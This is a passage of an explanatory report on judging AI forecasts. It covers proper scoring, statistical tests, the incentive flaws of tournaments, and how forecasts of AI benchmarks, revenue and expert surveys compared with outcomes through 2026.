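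With ten questions, the 60% forecaster wins if four or more events fail to happen, which has a 35% chance. With 100 questions, that forecaster's chance of winning is still about 12%.

The true probabilities are never known in practice, but MacKay gives a limit on the standard error that doesn't require them. If δ is the root mean square difference between two sets of forecasts, the standard error of their average Brier difference over n questions is at most δ/√n. For forecasts that differ by about ten percentage points on 100 questions, a lead of more than 0.02 would be good evidence of a real difference. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and he attributes the win to luck.

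Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. It uses the log score to compare a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contain random errors. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beats the perfect one about 24% of the time.

Writing more questions can help when few outcomes are available. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to generate 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. But those questions were mostly about current affairs and closed within three months, so they can't show who is good at forecasting AI years ahead.

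### Questions that move together

These sample sizes assume independent questions. If each pair of score differences has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten questions count as 5.3, a hundred as 9.2 and a thousand as 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 10, so no number of such questions could replace the 320 independent ones.

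AI benchmarks are probably correlated because they partly measure the same thing, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine them. If progress is unusually fast in a given year, scores on most benchmarks should therefore exceed their forecasts.

Suppose fast and slow years are equally likely, and each event has a 90% chance of happening in a fast year and a 50% chance in a slow one. The overall probability is still 70%, but the outcomes now have a correlation of 0.19, which limits the effective number of independent outcomes to about five. With many questions about one year, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by about 0.05 if the year is fast and loses by about 0.03 if it is slow. The worse forecaster therefore wins about half the time, however many questions there are.

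The direction of the disagreements also matters. Ann gave every event a higher probability than Ben did, so a fast year would help her on every question. If she had given higher probabilities on half the questions and lower ones on the rest, by similar amounts, the effect of a fast year would largely cancel. People who disagree about the overall pace of AI rarely disagree in this balanced way, so it is safer to average their score differences within each year and treat each year as one observation.

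### Overlapping forecast periods

Score differences are also correlated when forecast periods overlap, as they do for one-year forecasts issued every quarter. Economists often handle this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasters over T dates:

DM = d̄ / √( [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎)] / T )

Here d̄ is the average score difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k dates apart. The horizon h is the number of steps from forecast to outcome, which is 4 for one-year forecasts issued quarterly. With many dates, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

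If differences one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the expression in square brackets is four times γ₀, so the correct standard error is twice what it would be for independent forecasts.

The test becomes unreliable with few dates because it has to estimate all the covariances from them. Eight quarterly forecasts provide only five pairs that are three quarters apart. The estimated variance can even be negative. This happens when h is 2 and four successive differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. A common small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by

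√( [T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T] / T )

and compares it with a Student t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight quarterly forecasts the factor is 0.56, so the original statistic has to exceed about 4.2 instead of 1.96. For four, the factor is zero and the test can't find any difference.

The test also doesn't correct for related questions on the same date, so the analyst first has to average their score differences into one per date. The test assumes that the expected difference stays stable over time, which is doubtful if one forecaster does better when progress is fast and the other when it is slow.

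Checking the result after every model release makes it more likely that a chance difference between forecasters will look significant at some point. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* provides confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the analyst stops checking. They are wider than intervals designed for a single check.

### Choices that change a ranking

Suppose Ann leads by 0.02 on each of eight one-year questions, and Ben leads by 0.05 on each of two three-year questions. If every question has the same weight, Ann wins by 0.006. If the one-year and three-year groups have equal weight, Ben wins by 0.015. Either choice is defensible, but the organiser should choose before seeing the scores. The grading of the AI 2027 scenario has also led to a dispute over weights.

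Forecasters may also revise their answers while a question is open. A platform can average the score over that whole period, which rewards people who update quickly. For a five-year question, this average mixes forecasts made five years ahead with forecasts made in the final week. Someone comparing how well people forecast five years ahead should score only the forecasts in place at the start. Metaculus calls a score taken at one specified moment a "spot" score.

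Forecasters who join a question late have an advantage if the platform averages their scores only over the days on which they had a forecast, because later days are usually easier. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) handles this by giving them the group's median score for every day before their first forecast. Forecasters can also benefit from leaving early. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative let people quit a question and receive no scores for the remaining days, so they could leave when a forecast began to look bad. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, doesn't allow withdrawals for this reason.

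Skipped questions also distort a forecaster's average score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters who want a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions even if they know the exact probability. Someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, because even the best possible forecast would raise that average. Many of the most useful questions about AI have probabilities in that range.

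### Metaculus's Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus deals with these problems through two scores based on the log score, both with higher values better. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes/no question, if p is the probability given to what happened, it is

Baseline = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

A forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. But 50% is a weak baseline when most questions resolve the same way. In their paper on automated questions, Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of Metaculus's yes/no questions resolve yes. Someone who answered 30% every time would average about +12. According to Metaculus, the average on yes/no questions was +13 as of November 2023, although forecasters who joined questions late lowered that figure.

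The Peer score subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the question from the forecaster's own log score, then multiplies the difference by 100. Log scores here are ln p, so higher is better. Difficulty cancels because everyone answers the same question. However, the result depends on who else takes part, so +10 is harder to achieve against experts than against beginners. Sempere and Lawsen point out that someone could improve a relative score by creating fake accounts that forecast badly.

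Metaculus averages both scores over the question's planned life, counting the time before a person's first forecast as 0. For the Peer score, this treats a late entrant as average for the missing days. In tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their Peer scores, with 0 for a skipped question. It usually gives highly correlated questions lower weights, which stops one group of them from dominating the result but doesn't add independent evidence.

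Forecasters can still get a positive Peer score by copying the crowd. If three people forecast 40%, 60% and 80%, a fourth who copies the median scores +3.9 if the event happens and +9.6 if it doesn't. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions.

### A rule that rewarded exaggeration

Some platforms used a scoring method that encouraged dishonest forecasts even though it was based on the Brier score. Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites run by Cultivate Labs averaged a forecaster's score over the days a question was open, then multiplied it by the share of those days on which the forecaster had a forecast. If the question resolved early, the remaining days weren't counted. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this rule isn't proper.

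In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise, the question resolves no after a year. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened, 0% from then on. If it happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p is about 74%. An honest 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, against 0.026 for 74%. More generally, if the true probability is q and a no carries a weight of w relative to a yes, the best report is

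p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

Many AI questions, including the one about METR's 160-hour horizon, can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only after the deadline. Under the flawed rule, forecasters would gain by exaggerating the chance of an early crossing.

The solution is to weight each period by its share of the question's planned length, so that the first two weeks count for 2/52 even if the question resolves early. Metaculus does this by giving every day between an early resolution and the planned close a score of 0. In its example, a worker has a 20% chance of losing his job this week and, if he keeps it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. If the days after an early resolution were left out, starting at 99% would earn an expected score of +68, against +36 for honest forecasts. When those days are included as zeros, honest forecasts have the higher expected score, +56 against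 +48.

Good Judgment Inc told Sempere and Lawsen that it had already raised the flaw during an earlier government forecasting programme, where the other participants voted against fixing it. Its private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Its public site, GJ Open, still multiplies the relative Brier score by the share of "possible days" with an active forecast, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, dated August 2023. The flaw remains if those days end when the question resolves, but the FAQ doesn't specify whether they end then or at the planned close.

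CSET-Foretell became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It used relative Brier scores until it closed, and RAND has preserved the rankings. Relative Brier scoring may have rewarded exaggeration on questions that could resolve early, which matters when using such rankings to choose AI forecasters.

### Contests that pay only the winner

Even a proper score can produce dishonest forecasts if only the top few people win prizes. A forecaster in tenth place gains little from a small improvement, but an extreme forecast might move her into first.

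Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions and 30 other participants. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. She raised this to 17.3% by distorting her forecasts on two questions. The benefit of distorting one forecast was much smaller with about ten questions, but the simulated questions were independent. When AI questions are correlated, a forecaster can shift all her forecasts toward a year of fast or slow progress.

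A large field also makes a lucky winner more likely. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) considers 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%. A perfectly accurate forecaster always scores exactly 25 points, where lower is better. A contestant who says 60% on every question has an expected score of 26, but has roughly a one-in-six chance of scoring below 25. With hundreds of contestants, some of the less accurate ones will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

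Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, with nothing for negative totals. It describes this as essentially proper when there are enough independent questions. With few or correlated questions, squaring still rewards risk. A forecaster guaranteed a total of 20 has a squared score of 400, while one with a 25% chance of 60 and a 75% chance of zero has an expected total of only 15 but an expected squared score of 900.

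A lottery can remove the incentive to gamble. With N forecasters and Brier scores between 0 and 1, the organiser can set each person's chance of winning at

(1/N) × (1 + others' average penalty − own penalty)

These chances add up to 1, and each person's chance falls in a straight line as their penalty rises, so honest forecasts give the best chance of winning. But greater skill raises that chance only slightly. Among ten people, someone with a penalty of 0.20 when the others average 0.25 has a 10.5% chance instead of 10%. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, writes that the company has tried probabilistic rewards and found them somewhat helpful.

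Contests also discourage people from sharing information, since rivals can use it. According to RAND, the RAND x Metaculus Policy Challenge addressed this by offering separate prizes of up to $1,600 per person for useful comments.

### Rewards that arrive years later

A reward that depends on a distant outcome can distort forecasts even under a proper scoring rule. A CSET-Foretell user quoted by Sempere and Lawsen explained that a yes on an antitrust question would earn him many points soon, while a no would probably come only after five years, when he expected not to care about his score. If a forecaster gives a late penalty half the weight of an early one, the formula for the best report applies with w = 0.5, and a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 18%. If he ignores late penalties completely, his best report is 100%.

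The organiser can prevent this by paying everyone on the planned closing date, even if the event happens early. But people may not work hard for a payment that is years away. Smaller prizes for related short-range questions or for predicting other forecasters' answers can keep them involved, although both have the weaknesses described earlier.

Prediction markets have a similar problem because a bet ties up money until it resolves. *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, notes that scoring people by profit discourages long-term forecasts. If a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar in five years, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance can expect a return of only about 3% a year. She may not trade, even though she thinks the price is wrong.

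Forecasters also have to trust that someone will still be around to score their forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors published 409 questions, but RAND's archive contains scores for only 298.

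## How forecasts of benchmark scores and other yearly indicators have fared

Since 2021 several organisers have collected forecasts of AI indicators with fixed deadlines, and enough deadlines have passed to compare many of the forecasts with the outcomes. The organisers asked different questions and scored the forecasts differently, so the results can't be combined into one number, but most show whether progress was faster or slower than forecasters expected.

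### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked for predictions of the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures, and Something Something v2 tests action recognition in video. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, submitted full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

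| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |

Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025.

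The 50.3% on MATH came from a model called Minerva, whose results appeared on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the central forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. That forecast was reasonable for a year without a breakthrough, but the forecast distribution gave a jump this large almost no chance. MATH was new and few systems had attempted it, which was a reason to forecast a wider range. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on Lambada, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

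Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be, but this doesn't explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the 50.3% result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, for a 2026 MATH forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

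Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the Metaculus community about level with Steinhardt and puts Hypermind last, because its MMLU forecast had again missed by a wide margin. This ranking is informal, is based largely on two questions, and was made by one of the forecasters being ranked. Still, Hypermind did worse on MMLU even though its forecasts closed about a month after the others, which gave its forecasters more information.

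Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check those too. He had listed most of the improvements that later raised the MATH score, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The contest rules also affected the result, because they excluded a version of the winning method that scored about ten points higher but had used disallowed training data.

### Metaculus's AI questions

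In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions after a critic described its performance on yes/no questions as near chance. The review covered 64 yes/no questions and 88 numerical ones. Metaculus rescaled the numerical answers so that each question's range ran from 0 to 1, which makes the two columns below roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes/no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
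|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted aggregate | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50%, or a uniform distribution) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The community's skill relative to the baseline was 17% on yes/no questions and 44% on numerical ones. The weighted aggregate, which gives more influence to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes, did better on the yes/no questions but slightly worse on the numerical ones. One of the review's authors noted that the community had already been overconfident on its worst numerical questions and that the adjustment made this worse.

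The yes/no result is better than chance, but not by a secure margin. The community's lead over the baseline is 0.043, and MacKay's limit puts the standard error of that difference at up to about 0.03 if the community's probabilities were typically 20 to 25 percentage points away from 50%. The community's score of 0.207 doesn't show poor calibration either, because in Metaculus's simulation a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse nearly a quarter of the time. The numerical result is firmer, because when Metaculus resampled the questions, the community fell to the level of the baseline less than 0.1% of the time.

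Both baselines are easy to beat, since neither uses any knowledge of the subject. Metaculus also averaged each score over the time the question was open, so the results don't show how accurate the community's forecasts were a year or more ahead.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a narrower set of questions, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had resolved by June 2023. Over all the questions, the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles of Metaculus's aggregate forecasts, which suggests no overall bias.

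The spread was even overall because two opposite errors offset each other. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing hardware and the number of AI papers grew more slowly. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. More outcomes fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas calibrated forecasts would have had four times as many between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

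Prieto doubts that all these questions were about AI progress. Some concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and counts of papers over six months may depend on conference dates. The aggregate forecast had an average log score of 0.701 (higher is better, and a uniform distribution gets 0). This was well below the average of 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, perhaps because the AI questions were harder. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead.

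### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament's 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion from June to October 2022. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their final changes by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

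The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 included four about AI performance. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests the understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
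|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures probably give the chance of a result at least that high, or at least that early. If so, a calibrated forecaster would average 50% over many such questions. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY would then mean that the result was close to their median forecast, and even their 21.4% for MATH would be an ordinary miss. All four superforecaster figures are at or below 20.1%. A calibrated forecaster would get four figures that low less than 0.2% of the time if the questions were independent, but these were not, because progress in language models affected all four outcomes.

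Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

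Individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI questions alone, the no-change forecast would have been badly wrong.

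### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, kept its survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The 421 respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

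The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the last column shows how often it did. If the survey updated a starting value, the table shows the updated one.

| Indicator | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
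| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

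An accurate median doesn't show that individual forecasts were calibrated. If half the respondents had been certain of 20% on FrontierMath and half of 61%, the median could have been 40.5% even though everyone was wrong.

The intervals test calibration more directly. On average, they contained the outcome 81% of the time for the five benchmarks and 77% for all seven indicators, close to the 80% that respondents intended. But only a little over a third of those who answered each question gave a valid interval. The hundreds of intervals also cover the same seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate questions would. The figure for OSWorld may have been calculated before its outcome was corrected.

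The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the final score because opposite errors largely cancelled when the organisers pooled the answers. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch reports that the median was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The starting and final scores also came from different sources, which makes the close match harder to interpret.

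The o3 announcement also raised the starting score on SWE-bench Verified, from 55% to 71.7%. The median forecast was 7.1 points too high, while a forecast of no change from 71.7% would have been 9.2 points too low. On a log-odds scale, which allows for gains slowing as scores approach 100%, the no-change forecast was slightly closer (off by 0.51 rather than 0.55). But some people forecast before the o3 announcement, so they didn't have the 71.7% score that the no-change forecast uses.

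Epoch looked through the explanations that some respondents gave to find reasons for the larger errors. On Cybench, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking abilities. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts exceeded 1.82, the average of the maximum possible scores on its seven tasks, so respondents could have ruled them out without knowing anything about AI progress.

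Forecasters underestimated revenue more than any other real-world measure, partly because the survey's starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch puts combined revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, compared with the survey's $4.7 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the higher start. The outdated start therefore explains nearly half the error on a log scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

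Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Many doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge skill.

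### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Murphy and colleagues describe the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel surveys as a way to map disagreements about AI's future and the reasons for them. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most of its questions are still open, but two results already show in which direction the forecasts for 2026 are likely to be wrong.

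In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, although scores on later problem sets may be lower.

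The score rose more than ability is known to have risen. A reader's comment on that report noted that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, five out of 15 gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 62% for the underlying accuracy, which includes the panel's 14%. But the panel was forecasting the best reported score, so a lucky result counts in full. With many models attempting such small sets, forecasters should have expected luck to raise the record somewhat.

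The second result concerns METR's 80% time horizon. In a survey that opened in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's May reading of 3 hours 6 minutes was above the public's median, and a further 10% increase would put it above the experts'. The final value will depend on METR's readings up to the end of December, and the suite change in November may complicate the comparison.

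One individual forecast of the 50% horizon also looks too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The longest horizon when the forecast was made was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. If the 40 hours that Faisal reported for November is right, the median was at least 0.7 doublings too low, and the unadjusted trend was at least one doubling too low.

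Forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability are harder to judge. In another wave of the panel, superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. These dates come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) by Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it certifies superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on the benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable, so AI had not clearly beaten the baseline.

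Results from Metaculus are further evidence that the panel's dates are probably too late. An AI system won the Metaculus seasonal cup in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate summer contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates a p-value of 0.935 for the summer lead, so the contest doesn't show which team is better.

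As of early December 2026, the 2026 AI Digest survey has no final results because its year-end questions are unresolved. The survey closed on 25 January 2026 and asked about benchmark scores, company revenue, uplift and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten personal predictions for the year as of 13 August and considers at least one already wrong. It predicted that AI would not be able to play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or much help from the surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. A prediction that something won't happen by the end of the year can fail at any time but can't succeed until the year ends, so an August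 review of such predictions will find more failures than successes.

### Benchmarks and real-world measures

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark progress. Across Steinhardt's first year, the tournament, the AI Digest survey and LiveCodeBench Pro, 12 of 14 measures of AI performance exceeded the central forecast. The two exceptions were adversarial CIFAR-10 and SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues' trend-based forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high.

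The size of the underestimates has varied greatly. The AI Digest survey's medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated the MATH score by a factor of four. AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress, so their accuracy may not be typical of experts. The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro suggests that experts in general still underestimate benchmark scores.

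Forecasts of real-world indicators have missed in both directions. Forecasters overestimated growth in AI papers and public concern about technology, but underestimated revenue. In the AI Digest survey, assuming no change would have beaten the median forecast on public concern but done far worse on revenue. A forecaster therefore can't correct for past errors by raising every benchmark forecast and lowering every forecast of real-world effects.

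Epoch suggests that respondents did worse on real-world indicators partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The outdated revenue figure fits this explanation. Data on public concern did exist, but the percentage was small and had hardly changed, and many respondents seem to have chosen a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### Experts and generalists

The tournament offers the best direct comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI, and experts did better on all four AI outcomes. With each outcome treated as a yes/no event, experts had an average log penalty of 1.55 and superforecasters 2.60. If the four outcomes were independent, these penalties would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If one surprise about language models caused all four errors, averaging the penalties and counting them as a single observation is safer, and reduces the factor to about 2.8.

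Part of the experts' lead may have come from hearing about new results sooner. Steinhardt reports that in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due, and experts may have heard of it in time. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, but not to the level of the experts' forecasts.

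The experts may also have expected faster change in general. They overestimated climate technology by more than superforecasters did:

| Climate indicator for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

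Someone who always expects rapid technological change would beat a more cautious forecaster on AI but lose on these two questions, so the AI experts' lead in a period of fast AI progress is weak evidence that they would also recognise a slowdown. The comparison doesn't show that AI experts are generally too optimistic, because the climate and AI experts were different people.

More recent forecasts show smaller differences between experts and superforecasters. The panel's two groups gave almost the same answer on the 80% horizon, and the institute says they usually expect similar progress. When they disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress.

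### Question selection and shared surprises

The choice of questions can decide whether forecasters seem too cautious or too optimistic. Forecasts on Prieto's 69 questions showed no overall bias only because the questions mixed benchmarks with hardware and paper counts. The same forecasters would have looked too cautious if only the benchmarks had been reported, and too optimistic if only the paper counts had been.

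Organisers also tend to choose benchmarks on which current systems do badly, since a nearly solved benchmark leaves little to predict. The best score on a new benchmark can rise a long way but cannot fall, so large surprises are almost always upward. Forecasters can allow for this by giving more probability to high scores. But forecast errors on new, difficult benchmarks are a poor guide to errors on older ones, where scores may be close to their limit.

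The 12 upward errors out of 14 are also weaker evidence of a consistent bias than they appear, because the outcomes are related. If the outcomes were independent and errors in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more upward errors would occur less than 1% of the time. But MATH and MMLU each appear twice in the count, and Minerva's result affected both MATH questions. The AI Digest benchmarks all depend on models released in one year, and Epoch notes that their scores are strongly correlated. Averaging within each exercise leaves four observations, from periods that partly overlap. Even if all four erred in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

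## How forecasts of dates and the AI 2027 scenario have fared

Most forecasts of when AI will match human workers name dates that are still years or decades away, so no one can check them yet. Long-range forecasts in other fields and AI researchers' 2016 forecasts of nearer milestones give some idea of how far to trust them. Enough time has also passed to check the first predictions in AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025.

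### Older long-range forecasts

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few studies that graded large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned another, but he concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One, from 1964, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the forecast comes true in a different decade under each reading. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One, from 1967, was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The graders found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

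Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so graders couldn't check their calibration, and there was usually no baseline for comparison. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever checked the forecasts afterward, so the forecasters had little reason to take care.

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these problems. Some of its questions concerned events 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. People sometimes cite the study as showing that expert accuracy declines towards chance after five years. Muehlhauser agrees that accuracy declines, but found the decline smaller than he had expected.

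### Accuracy at different distances

TheVALUE of forecasting closer to the answer is hard to see when forecasts on different questions are pooled. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years before the answer was known. Across all forecasts, the correlation between the Brier score and how far ahead the forecast was made was almost zero, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the answer were generally more accurate.

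Pooling can hide this pattern because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and distant future. In this invented example, the first question is about an unlikely event and the second is a close call:

| Question | Brier score of the early forecast | Brier score of the late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Closes in five years | 0.06 (five years ahead) | 0.02 (one month ahead) |
| Closes in three months | 0.25 (three months ahead) | 0.20 (one week ahead) |

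The later forecast is more accurate on both questions. But the forecast made five years ahead is more accurate than both forecasts on the three-month question, so someone who pooled all four could conclude that forecasting further ahead doesn't reduce accuracy. To measure how quickly accuracy declines, an analyst needs forecasts of the same event made at several different times before it.

niplav also tried to estimate the distance at which forecasts become no better than guessing. For the pooled forecasts, the answer ranged from one day to 18 years, depending on the site and the type of curve. These data therefore give no usable limit on how far ahead people can forecast.

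### The AI Impacts surveys

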